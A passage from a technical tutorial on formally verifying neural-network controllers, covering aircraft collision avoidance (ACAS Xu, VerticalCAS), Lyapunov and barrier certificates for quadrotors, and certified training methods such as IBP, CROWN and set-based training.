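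Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With boxes half as wide in position and speed, they proved the quantised system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million pieces. The proof covers less than a fifth of the original speed range. The lowest speed it covers is about 1,100 km/h, close to the speed of sound, so it would be little use for a typical unmanned aircraft.

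The proof failed again for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. Refinement led to a real counterexample with the ownship at 964.1 ft/s, in which the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when their vertical separation ran out. The verdict therefore depends on a violation of only 1.5 feet, whereas the first two flights broke the 500-foot limit by about 200 feet or more.

The proof is also limited because the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, get 2,400 feet closer in a second, enough to cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, though the counterexamples don't need this extension.

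### What random simulation missed

To compare their method with ordinary testing, Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. They drew the starting states uniformly from the whole operating range and repeated the experiment 100 times for each kind of encounter.

| | Same altitude throughout | Approaching vertically |
|---|---|---|
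| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Simulation would have been enough to show that the system is unsafe for aircraft at the same altitude, but for aircraft approaching vertically, at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no collisions. The backward search also found collisions at ownship speeds of nearly 1,000 ft/s, whereas an engineer who had seen all 300 million simulation runs might have concluded that speeds above 500 ft/s were safe.

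Unlike the counterexamples, the simulations provide an estimate of how common collisions are. At the same altitude, about one in 88,000 encounters ended in a collision. The encounters were drawn uniformly, so this rate doesn't apply to real air traffic, where some combinations of speed and direction are much more common than others.

### Forward analysis of a simpler system

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved closed-loop safety for Horizontal CAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. Its 40 networks have half as many units per layer as ACAS Xu's, and the proof fixes the speeds at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder.

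They divided the state space into 74.1 million cells and used a neural network verifier to find every advisory that the networks could issue within each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours. They then worked forwards from every state 80 seconds before the loss of vertical separation, repeatedly adding the cells that the aircraft could enter in the next second. With ideal manoeuvres, the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart, more than twice the required 500.

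The method over-approximates in two ways. It treats an advisory as possible throughout a cell if the network issues it anywhere in that cell, and it counts a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft can reach only one corner. A path through the cells can therefore enter a cell at one corner and leave from the opposite one, although no real flight makes that jump. If such a path ends in a collision, the result is inconclusive because the collision may not be real. This happened when Julian and Kochenderfer gave both aircraft the same speed, because the over-approximation let the intruder gradually get closer than it really could.

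The same difficulty arises in a simpler problem. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, studied a weak car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Their analysis divides the state space into cells. On one part of the slope, the car can only just climb. If the cells there are too large, the analysis finds that a car in one of them might still be in it a second later, and so might be stuck forever. With 341,523 cells, including smaller ones where the car moves slowly, they could prove that the car always reaches the top.

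For the fixed speeds used in the Horizontal CAS proof, Bak and Tran proved the quantised version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds. Their server had 128 virtual processors, so the proof used at most about 2.2 CPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of what the forward analysis needed. However, this backward proof covers only networks with rounded inputs, while the forward proof covers the original Horizontal CAS networks.

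*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) applied forward analysis to ACAS Xu itself. In about 12 days, the analysis proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states considered and was inconclusive for the rest.

### How the pilot's response changes the verdict

VerticalCAS, another open-source system, issues orders to climb or descend. Julian and Kochenderfer tested how much a pilot's acceleration could vary before their proof failed. They assumed the intruder flew level and required a vertical gap of at least 100 feet when the aircraft lost horizontal separation.

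| Allowed variation in acceleration | Gap proved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 ft | Proved safe |
| ±2 ft/s² | 215 ft | Proved safe |
| ±4 ft/s² | 113 ft | Proved safe |
| ±5 ft/s² | 101 ft | Proved safe |
| ±6 ft/s² | 12 ft | Inconclusive |

The networks are the same in every row. Widening the set of pilot responses lowers the proved gap until it falls below the requirement.

A VerticalCAS benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues, from the same competition as the docking task, settles a similar question, with a yes in some cases and a no in others. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. For most advisories, the pilot may choose among several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach each analysed two cases. In the first, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in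 the second, the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

| Initial climb rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| −22.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Shown unsafe |
| −25.5 ft/s | Shown unsafe | Shown unsafe |
| −28.5 ft/s | Shown unsafe | Shown unsafe |

The two tools agreed on every entry. At −22.5 ft/s, the same controller on the same aircraft is safe or unsafe depending on which pilot responses the operating set contains, regardless of how tight the bound is.

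Suppose the network immediately orders a climb when the ownship is 129 feet above the intruder. If the pilot accelerates upwards at 9.4 ft/s², the middle value, the gap shrinks to about 103 feet before it starts to grow. At 8.05 ft/s², the lowest value allowed, it shrinks to about 98 feet. A difference of 1.3 ft/s² in the pilot's response is therefore enough to break the requirement.

The "proved safe" entry in the last column is slightly weaker than it looks, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest in one second may not be the worst over ten seconds. A different acceleration could lead the network to issue a worse advisory later. The "shown unsafe" entries mean that the aircraft broke the benchmark's limit, which is not in itself a collision, since they still have at least 15 seconds of horizontal separation when the test ends.

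### Newer work

Open-loop properties can support a safety argument if they come from the physics of the encounter. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) worked out the region where each advisory is safe, checked whether neural networks ever issued it outside that region, and found thousands of unsafe cases.

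*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) extended this idea to unlimited time. Its method starts with a *control envelope*, a set of rules for which advisories are permitted in each state. Earlier researchers had proved that any controller that obeys these rules avoids collisions forever. Checking that a network obeys them requires only open-loop analysis, but the earlier proof turns the result into a closed-loop guarantee.

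Two of the eight VerticalCAS networks passed when the intruder was in level flight, the ones that take over after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six failed, and the tool listed all the unsafe regions for each, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one example, the network reverses an earlier order to climb, and a collision follows six seconds later. The tool's approximate analysis produced false counterexamples for the "do not climb" network, which passed only because the tool also checked apparent counterexamples exactly. When the intruder climbed or descended, even the two networks that had passed produced counterexamples.

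These failures don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS, because it covered different networks and starting states. Their proof followed encounters from the point where alerts begin, whereas Teuber and colleagues allowed any state from which a collision was still avoidable, including states that a real encounter might never reach. Teuber and colleagues also left "clear of conflict" advisories out of the analysis, so their two positive results don't cover every advisory the networks can issue.

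Christensen and colleagues instead address whether a compressed controller still agrees with its table. Their *Safety Nets* combine a network with a small lookup table that stores the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In their best configurations for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the network handles at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system matches the original table at every grid point. However, if the original table leads to a collision, so does the Safety Net. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so it is unclear whether perfect compression would have prevented the collisions they found.

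Backward search is harder for most other controllers. Bak and Tran could compute predecessors exactly because the aircraft's motion is linear for each fixed advisory, and they could list the boxes because the networks have few inputs. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm directly computes predecessor sets for nonlinear plants with neural controllers. Its method encloses the predecessors in a box, then looks for the largest part of the box from which the system is certain to enter the target set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* combines such backward analysis with forward analysis, since either can be enough to prove safety.

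## A quadrotor's stability region: certificates that cover too little

A hovering drone has to return to its position after a gust, so the engineer wants to know its region of attraction, the full set of states from which it recovers. A stability certificate is a set of states, and it is valid only if the drone recovers from every one of them. Unlike a loose upper bound, a loose certificate is too small, because it leaves out some of the states from which the drone recovers.

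### The decrease condition

The pendulum's certificate relied on a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. To certify a region for the drone, the engineer picks a box B of states to study and a threshold ρ. She then has to prove that, for every state x in B with V(x) < ρ,

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ lies in B,

where x⁺ is the state one time step later and κ is a small positive number, say 0.1.

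Let S be the set of states in B where V is below ρ. As with the pendulum's ellipse, the two conditions keep any run that starts in S inside it. V falls by at least 10% at each step, so after 50 steps it is below 1% of its starting value. V is zero only at the target, so the drone settles there. S is the certified region of attraction, and it lies inside the true one. As with the docking certificate, the proof only requires checking one step ahead.

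The proof is hardest near the target, because V and its decrease both approach zero there and even a tiny overestimate of V(x⁺) makes the check fail. The example code in the tutorial by Li and colleagues accepts V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶, which guarantees only that V falls to about 10⁻⁵. If V is the squared distance from the target in metres, the drone is then within about 3 mm of the target, close enough for most purposes.

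### How a certificate can cover almost nothing

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point in the plane that moves 10% closer to the target at every step. If V is the squared distance to the target, each step multiplies it by 0.81, so the decrease condition holds at every state. The true region of attraction is the whole plane, but if B is the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate and ρ is above 2, the certified region is only that square.

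If we multiply V by 10,000 and set ρ to 1, both sides of the decrease condition grow by the same factor, so the proof still works. But V is then below ρ only within 0.01 of the target, and the certified region covers less than 0.01% of the square. The controller is unchanged and still recovers from everywhere.

Engineers often train the controller and the Lyapunov function V together, penalising violations of the decrease condition. The condition applies only where V is below ρ, so training can remove every violation by making V at least ρ almost everywhere. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) call this a trivial solution with a "vacuously small" stability region.

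Both teams prevent it with an extra term in the training loss. Yang and colleagues choose states that they want the region to cover and penalise each one where V is above ρ. Shi and colleagues draw random states from the box and, if the share inside the region is below a chosen target, penalise the ones outside. A higher target makes training harder.

### Checking only the states that matter

Yang and colleagues applied their method to a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are its horizontal and vertical position, its tilt, and the rates at which these change. The controller is a small neural network. V is quadratic, so the certified region is an ellipsoid, cut off where it reaches the sides of the box.

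Earlier methods required V to decrease at every state in the box. They then took the largest region of the form V < ρ that fitted inside the box. In the example of the point in the plane, that region is a circle, which covers 79% of the square. The uncovered share grows quickly with the number of dimensions, since a ball fills only 8% of the smallest cube around it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

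No verifier could have proved the old requirement for the quadrotor, because during training Yang and colleagues could always find states in the box where V failed to decrease. Their version requires a decrease only where V is below ρ, and it lets the region extend to the sides of the box. They also used it to certify larger regions for controllers that an earlier team had trained for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. They kept the same controllers and the same V, so in those two cases the whole gain came from the analysis.

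Yang and colleagues trained the quadrotor's controller by repeatedly attacking it to find states that violated the condition, then adding those states to the training data. When the attack found no more, they used alpha-beta-CROWN to prove the condition over the whole box, which took 1.1 hours.

They also certified a harder version, in which the drone can't measure its state directly and a second network estimates it from only a few laser distance readings. Control engineers call this *output feedback*, as opposed to *state feedback*. This model leaves out horizontal motion, but V has to cover the four remaining state variables and the error in the estimate of each, for a total of eight dimensions. Verification took 8.9 hours and produced the first formal stability certificate for a quadrotor with neural output feedback.

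A large certified region is not evidence of safety if the proof has a gap. Yang and colleagues found that the earlier team's verification code for a vertical take-off aircraft skipped parts of the box it was supposed to check. When they corrected the code, the earlier training method no longer produced a controller that passed.

### Training on the verifier's own bounds

An attack tests one state at a time, while a verifier has to bound the violation over a whole piece of the box. Even if the network satisfies the condition at every state in a piece, the verifier's bound may be too loose to prove it. The verifier then has to split the piece, perhaps many times, and this splitting took most of the 8.9 hours.

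CT-BaB, a method by Shi and colleagues, trains the controller and V to lower the certified bounds directly. Linear bound propagation computes these bounds through a sequence of differentiable operations, so training can adjust the weights to reduce them like any other loss.

A single bound over the whole box would be far too loose to guide training, so CT-BaB starts with about 46,000 pieces for the state-feedback quadrotor and computes a bound for each. After every pass through the pieces, it halves those it hasn't yet proved, so most of the splitting happens where the bounds are loosest. It cuts each piece along the dimension that gives the lowest total loss for the two halves. By the end of training there were 29 million pieces, of which CT-BaB could prove 95.6% without further splitting. Alpha-beta-CROWN then split the rest until it had proved the condition over the whole box.

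The table compares the two methods, using figures from the 2026 version of Shi and colleagues' paper. The last column gives the certified region's volume as a share of the box they studied.

| Quadrotor and training method | Training | Verification | Total | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State feedback, trained against attacks | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.2 h | 0.06% |
| State feedback, CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.5 h | 1.0% |
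| Output feedback, trained against attacks | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.0 h | 0.0007% |
| Output feedback, CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 0.11% |

With state feedback, the certified region is 16 times larger by volume and verification is 80 times faster, but longer training uses up all the time saved. With output feedback, the region is 164 times larger and the total time falls by more than two thirds.

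Verification took 0.8 hours only because Shi and colleagues loaded the pieces from training into the verifier, so it didn't have to find a good way of splitting the box again. When it started from the undivided box, it had not finished after 12 hours. An engineer who started that way with a 12-hour limit would have recorded "unknown" for a controller that the same tool can certify.

It is also unclear how much of the larger volume is due to tighter analysis, because CT-BaB produces a different controller, which may recover from more states than the one Yang and colleagues trained. Neither paper measures the true region of attraction of its quadrotor. Yang and colleagues simulated flights, but started them inside the certified region, where they had already proved recovery.

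### When refinement stops helping

A certified region that grows as the analysis improves and then stops growing may still be smaller than the true region. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) reports a case where the growth stops, in a simulated robot arm with a soft joint. The four state variables are the angles and speeds of the motor and the arm. An optimiser computes the controller's gains, rather than the weights of a neural network, from 80 recorded time steps. It also computes a certificate that the arm stays within a given set of states.

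The arm has a limit on each variable, but no controller can always keep it inside the box that these limits form. If the motor is at its largest permitted angle and still turning outwards, it will be past the limit one step later whatever the torque. Modares and colleagues therefore start with a smaller polytope inside the box and look for the largest scaled copy that they can prove the arm never leaves.

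The arm's equations are nonlinear, so the analysis adds a penalty for their curvature. The first version uses the same penalty in every direction. The second adjusts it to the direction in which the equations curve, and later versions also divide the set into cells, which makes the penalty smaller. The volumes in the table follow from the scales, since the volume of a four-dimensional set is proportional to the fourth power of its scale.

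| Analysis | Certified scale | Share of the polytope's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Same penalty in every direction | 0.089 | 0.006% |
| Penalty adjusted to direction | 0.445 | 3.9% |
| Adjusted penalty, 2 × 2 cells | 0.791 | 39% |
| Adjusted penalty, 4 × 4 cells | 0.891 | 63% |
| Adjusted penalty, 8 × 8 cells | 0.891 | 63% |

An engineer who stopped at the first row would have an almost vacuous certificate, even though a controller can keep the arm safe over most of the polytope. The increase reflects changes in the controller as well as tighter analysis, because the optimiser computes a new controller each time.

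The penalty grows with the square of a cell's width, so the last refinement cut it to about a quarter, but the certified scale stayed the same. Something other than curvature must therefore have been limiting the scale, and even finer cells probably wouldn't help. This result doesn't show what the limit is. Perhaps no controller can keep the arm inside a larger copy of the set. But the method also fixes the set's shape, uses the same gains throughout and requires the state to land in a copy 1% smaller at each step. Relaxing any of these restrictions might allow a larger set.

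At a scale of 1, the polytope already touches the arm's speed limits, so a larger copy would break them. The largest possible scale for this shape is therefore between 0.891, the certified value, and 1, so no refinement could increase the certified scale by more than about 12%.

A method can also fail at every level of refinement on a set that is truly safe. In another example from Modares and colleagues, a state x between −1 and 0 moves to

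x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.2x³.

This function increases throughout the interval and maps −1 to −1 and 0 to 0, so the state never leaves the interval. To prove that the state can't fall below −1, we must show that −x⁺ is at most 1. The analysis adds a penalty of 0.6(x − c)² to −x⁺, where c is a reference point. The sum is convex, so its largest value is at one end of the interval, and only the two ends need checking.

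The coarsest test uses the reference point c = 0. The sum at x = −1 is then 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the test fails. If we cut the interval into N equal pieces and place c at the centre of each, the sum at x = −1 becomes 1 + 0.15/N². This approaches 1 as N grows but is always above it, so the test still fails. With c = −1, the sum is 1 at one end of the interval and 0.6 at the other, and the proof succeeds without any splitting. The obstacle was the choice of reference point, which splitting the interval more finely would not have revealed.

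To find where the true stability region ends, the engineer needs to run the drone from states outside the certified region. Any state from which it fails to recover is outside the true region, so failed runs limit the region from outside, while the certificate limits it from inside. If the drone recovers, the certificate may be too cautious about that state.

### Is the region large enough?

Whether a stability region is large enough depends on the states the drone will meet in operation. A region 164 times larger than an earlier paper's may still be too small to use, and the earlier region may have been large enough for some purposes.

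In many dimensions, volume is a poor guide to how far a region extends. For the state-feedback quadrotor, an ellipsoid with its axes along those of the box can fill at most 8% of the box. An ellipsoid of the same shape that fills 1% of the box would still reach 71% of the way from the centre to each side. The 164-fold increase in volume in eight dimensions corresponds to a region only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

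The output-feedback quadrotor shows why physical units matter. Its box covers heights within 10 cm of the target and vertical speeds up to 0.2 m/s. If both certified regions had the box's proportions, the older one would extend 3.8 cm above and below the target height, and the newer one 7.2 cm.

| Gust moves the drone by | Older region | Newer region |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | Recovery proved | Recovery proved |
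| 5 cm | Inconclusive | Recovery proved |
| 20 cm | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

These entries assume that the drone is in its target state except for its displacement. If the gust also tilts it or sets it moving, it leaves the region at a smaller displacement. The real ellipsoids may also be long in some directions and short in others, which a volume doesn't show. In the last row, even a certificate that filled the box would not help, because the engineer would have to start again with a larger box.

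She can check her own operating set directly. If it is a box inside B, she needs to show that V stays below ρ throughout it. A quadratic V is always largest at a corner of the box, so with six state variables she has to evaluate it at only 64 points. If some corners fail, she can record states from real flights and count how many lie in the certified region. From the states outside it, she can identify which manoeuvres lack a proof. A high count alone doesn't justify a worst-case claim, since the uncounted states may be the dangerous ones.

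The quadrotor proofs also assume that nothing disturbs the drone while it recovers. If a second gust hits, the drone's state afterward counts as a new starting state, which must also lie in the certified region.

### Barrier functions

Sometimes the drone only has to avoid certain states and doesn't need to settle anywhere. Engineers can then use a *control barrier function*, the safety counterpart of a Lyapunov function. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verify such functions when they take the form of neural networks. The function h must be negative at every unsafe state. Wherever h is zero or positive, some permitted command must satisfy

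rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. At the edge of the region h is zero, so that command stops h from falling any further, and the state stays inside.

The condition requires only that a safe command exists, and a learned controller might choose a different one. To use the certificate, the engineer can add a safety filter, which replaces any command that breaks the condition.

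Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. Their method classifies each piece as valid, invalid or inconclusive, and splits the inconclusive ones. For a cart that balances a pole, which has four state variables, it examined about three million pieces in 36 minutes. All six test systems scored 100% certified. But this score is the share of states that meet the conditions, and a safe state with negative h meets them automatically. A function that is negative everywhere would also score 100%, although its region would be empty. The score therefore has to be reported with the size of the region.

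In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on a planar quadrotor. They checked only pieces along the edge of the region, since a state has to cross the edge to leave. By computing tighter bounds on the slopes of the network's tanh units, they raised the share of proved pieces from 37.5% to 92.8% for the same network and cut the time from 25 minutes to 15. This doesn't yet prove safety, because the quadrotor might leave through one of the remaining pieces.

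The algorithm returns "UNSAFE" when it can't prove a piece even after splitting it. "Inconclusive" would be more accurate, since it hasn't found a state that violates the condition. The search can also miss parts of the edge. Zhang and colleagues lay a grid over the states and keep only the cells where h is positive at some corners and negative at others, so they miss the edge if it enters and leaves a cell between two corners. The quadrotor's grid has only six divisions per variable, so even a score of 100% would be a proof only if the search missed none of the edge.

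## A navigation robot: training a controller against a loose bound

CT-BaB certified a larger region for the quadrotor by training the controller to lower the verifier's bounds. Can such training work even with a bound too loose to certify an ordinary finished controller? The competition that included spacecraft docking also has a robot navigation benchmark for comparing training methods, where the robot drives around an obstacle.

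The robot's state is its position (x, y), heading and speed. Every 0.2 seconds, a neural network chooses a turn rate and an acceleration, each between −1 and 1. The robot starts at rest, with x and y each between 2.9 and 3.1, and must finish with both between −0.5 and 0.5. A square obstacle, where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2, blocks the straight route there, and the robot must stay out of it for the full six seconds.

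Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers for this task, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network using individual states, and the other was trained on whole sets of states.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 411.6 s, with repeated splitting | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 134.9 s with 640 pieces | Proved in 22.5 s with 25 pieces |
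| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | Proved in 32.6 s with 225 pieces |

CROWN-Reach had to split the starting square into pieces of 0.005 by 0.0125 for the ordinary controller, but pieces of 0.04 by 0.04 were small enough for the set-trained one.

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers meet the requirement from every permitted start. Training on sets therefore made the controller easier to prove safe, but no safer on this requirement. An engineer who had only JuliaReach, however, could have certified only the controller trained on sets.

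### Training on sets of states

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, developed the method for image classifiers. It represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all the points

c + Gβ, with every entry of β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each column of the matrix G is a direction in which the set extends. For each training example, the method takes four steps:

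1. It surrounds the input with a box that contains every version of it altered by at most ε.
2. It passes the box through the network. A layer's weighted sum turns one zonotope into another exactly. At each activation, the method uses a straight line in place of the curve and enlarges the zonotope to cover the error.
3. It computes a loss from the output zonotope: (1 − τ) × (ordinary loss at the centre) + (τ/ε) × (size of the zonotope). The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.
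4. It works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects this loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The size in step 3 includes the error added in step 2, so training reduces both the network's real sensitivity to its input and the verifier's overestimate of that sensitivity.

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to controllers. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right command for each state, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the total future reward of a command. For each state, the method computes a set that contains every command the controller might give if its sensors were wrong by up to ε. It carries out the command at the centre of the set and records the reward. It then adjusts the controller to raise the critic's estimate for the central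 command and to shrink the set. A second version also shrinks the range of the critic's estimates.

On a navigation task like the competition's, the simpler version took 4.35 seconds per ten training episodes, compared with 2.35 for ordinary training. Over the full 2,000 episodes, that adds almost seven minutes, about as much time as CORA saved in the competition. An engineer who verifies a controller only once, with CORA, might therefore save little time overall.

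### Interval bound propagation

Zonotopes track sets through a network fairly tightly. Much of the research on training classifiers instead uses *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which applies the crude interval arithmetic from the first section layer by layer.

Suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, which both compute ReLU(x + 1), and its output is 3h₁ − 2h₂. Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, the output equals h₁ and lies between 0 and 2.

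IBP bounds each neuron separately, between 0 and 2. Its lower bound on the output is therefore 3 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4 and its upper bound is 3 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 6, a range five times as wide as the true one.

Training can change the output weights, a and b. The network returns (a + b)h₁, and the IBP range has a width of 2(|a| + |b|). Any weights that add up to 1 leave the network's behaviour unchanged, but the range is narrowest when neither is negative. With a = b = 0.5, IBP gives exactly 0 to 2. If the output has to stay below 3, IBP now proves that it does, where before it was inconclusive, even though the network's output for every input is the same.

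Training can thus make a loose bound tight by favouring networks on which it is tight. Removing opposing weights had no downside here, but it can reduce accuracy in larger networks, where those weights are often useful.

### The certified training paradox

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether training against a tighter bound gives better results. They trained the same digit-reading network against five bounds, then certified each trained network with the bound used to train it.

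| Bound | Tightness score | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score reflects how many images each bound certifies on one ordinary network, over a range of perturbation sizes. DeepZ uses zonotopes, while hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) combine IBP with tighter methods. The loosest bound gave the best result, as it did in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP (R) was ahead by less than a percentage point.

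Another network of the same design, trained against attacks without any bound, withstood an attack on 91% of the images, but CROWN, the tightest of the five bounds, could certify only 11.9% at the same perturbation size. IBP certified about seven times as many on the network trained against the IBP bound.

If one bound is tighter than another on every network, a perfect training procedure would do at least as well with the tighter bound, because the tighter bound certifies at least as many images on whichever network is best for the looser one. But real training changes the weights in small steps that follow the slope of the loss, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of tighter bounds that can mislead this process.

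One problem is that CROWN's bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Take a network that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. To bound the output from below, CROWN puts a line of slope 0 or 1 under the ReLU's graph, whichever fits better. When w is just below 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and the lower bound is 1. When w is just above 0, it uses slope 1 and the bound drops almost to 0. The gradient of the loss on one side of the jump doesn't reflect this drop. IBP's lower bound stays at the true minimum of 1 on both sides.

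The paper calls the other property sensitivity. If we shift the first layer's weights steadily in one direction, IBP's bound changes in straight-line pieces. CROWN's bound is a ratio of polynomials in the size of the shift, and for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree could in theory be as high as 60,000. Even much simpler curves can have many dips where training gets stuck.

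Each of the four tighter bounds has at least one of these faults, so the main comparison can't show how much each fault matters. A second experiment isolates the effect of jumps. When Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's ranges by 1 on each side before every ReLU, the certified share fell from about 87% to 80%, so the extra looseness did harm. They then widened the ranges by varying amounts between 0 and 1, which makes the bound tighter than widening by 1 but introduces jumps. The share rose to 81.8% with few jumps, but fell to an average of 57% over four runs when jumps were a thousand times as frequent.

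### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and dips in the loss are the obstacle, removing them should let training with tight bounds outperform training with loose ones. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over many small random changes to those weights. This turns a jump into a slope and makes dips shallower. They certified all the networks with the same strong verifier, whichever bound the training had used.

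| Images and perturbation size | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 91.2% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Digits, large | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Photographs, small | 37.7% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| Photographs, large | 25.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, CROWN did slightly better than IBP for small perturbations, which supports the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues. For large perturbations, ordinary IBP training still gave the best results, and on photographs smoothing didn't help CROWN. Balauca and colleagues say it is unknown whether discontinuity, sensitivity and a general lack of smoothness account for the whole paradox.

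Averaging the slopes at only two sets of altered weights is a form of smoothing that takes less computation, which made it possible to train larger networks. For small perturbations of photographs, one of these networks reached 59.3% with CROWN, compared with 56.4% for a leading method based on IBP. But the IBP-based method reached 63.2% on a network with about 14 times as many weights, which would have taken too much computation to train with CROWN. A loose bound can therefore give better results simply because it takes less computation.

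Koller and colleagues also report mixed results. Their method certified 96.1% of digit images with zonotopes and 95.4% with intervals. On photographs of house numbers, however, it certified 39.6% with zonotopes, compared with 46.9% for standard IBP training.

### From classifiers to controllers

These comparisons all concern classifiers, which should give the same answer for every slightly altered version of an image. A controller, however, has to respond to changes in its state, so a training method that makes its commands vary less can also weaken its control.

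The trolley from the double integrator section shows the conflict. It starts within 1 m of its target, and the end stops are 5 m away. With the command u = −kx, its true range shrinks to 1 − k times its size at each step. The crude verifier treats the command as independent of the position, so its bound grows to 1 + k times its size at each step.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to get within 0.1 m of the target | 4 | 22 |
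| True range after ten steps | ±0.001 m | ±0.35 m |
| Crude bound after ten steps | ±58 m | ±2.6 m |
| Steps for which the crude bound proves it avoids the end stops | 3 | 16 |

The slower trolley is easier to certify but no safer, since neither trolley ever goes more than 1 m from the target. Training against the crude bound alone would lower k to 0, where the trolley never moves, whereas training against the exact range would raise k to 1, where it reaches the target in one step. A loose bound can therefore move a controller's parameters in the wrong direction even when nothing interferes with the optimisation.

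The method of Wendl and colleagues limits this effect by also rewarding the controller for doing its task. CT-BaB avoids it by bounding how V changes around the closed loop instead of penalising the spread of the commands. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses set computations to train and verify barrier functions together. The paradox could still affect such methods, since they also train by following the slope of a bound. But the classifier experiments don't show which bound would work best for a given controller.

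### Slower, or really safer?

Training a controller to shrink its set of commands can reduce its performance. When Wendl and colleagues trained a drone that moves only up and down, the controller trained this way climbed and descended more slowly and reached its goal later. With little or no sensor error, it could do worse than the ordinary controller. Putting less weight on the size of the command set recovers some of this performance but makes the controller somewhat less robust to large errors.

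In classifiers the cost can be much higher. Koller and colleagues compared their method with training against attacks on a standard set of photographs:

| | Trained against attacks | Trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 83.0% | 63.9% |
| Correct under attack | 67.4% | 55.2% |
| Certified by one quick pass | 0% | 37.8% |

The set-trained network is far easier to certify, but these figures don't show that it is more robust. Its true score under the worst permitted changes lies between 37.8% and 55.2%. The other network's lies between 0% and 67.4%, so that network could be more or less robust.

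For controllers, the evidence of a real gain in safety is stronger. The navigation task of Wendl and colleagues lasts eight seconds and, unlike the competition's version, includes errors in the robot's observations. With small errors, the ordinary controller drove into the obstacle in some runs, whereas they proved that the set-trained controller avoids it. The set-trained controller is therefore safer on this task, however loose the bound was. The paper also reports that CORA and CROWN-Reach verified an ordinary controller in times close to the competition's, so that test presumably didn't include the errors that cause the collisions.

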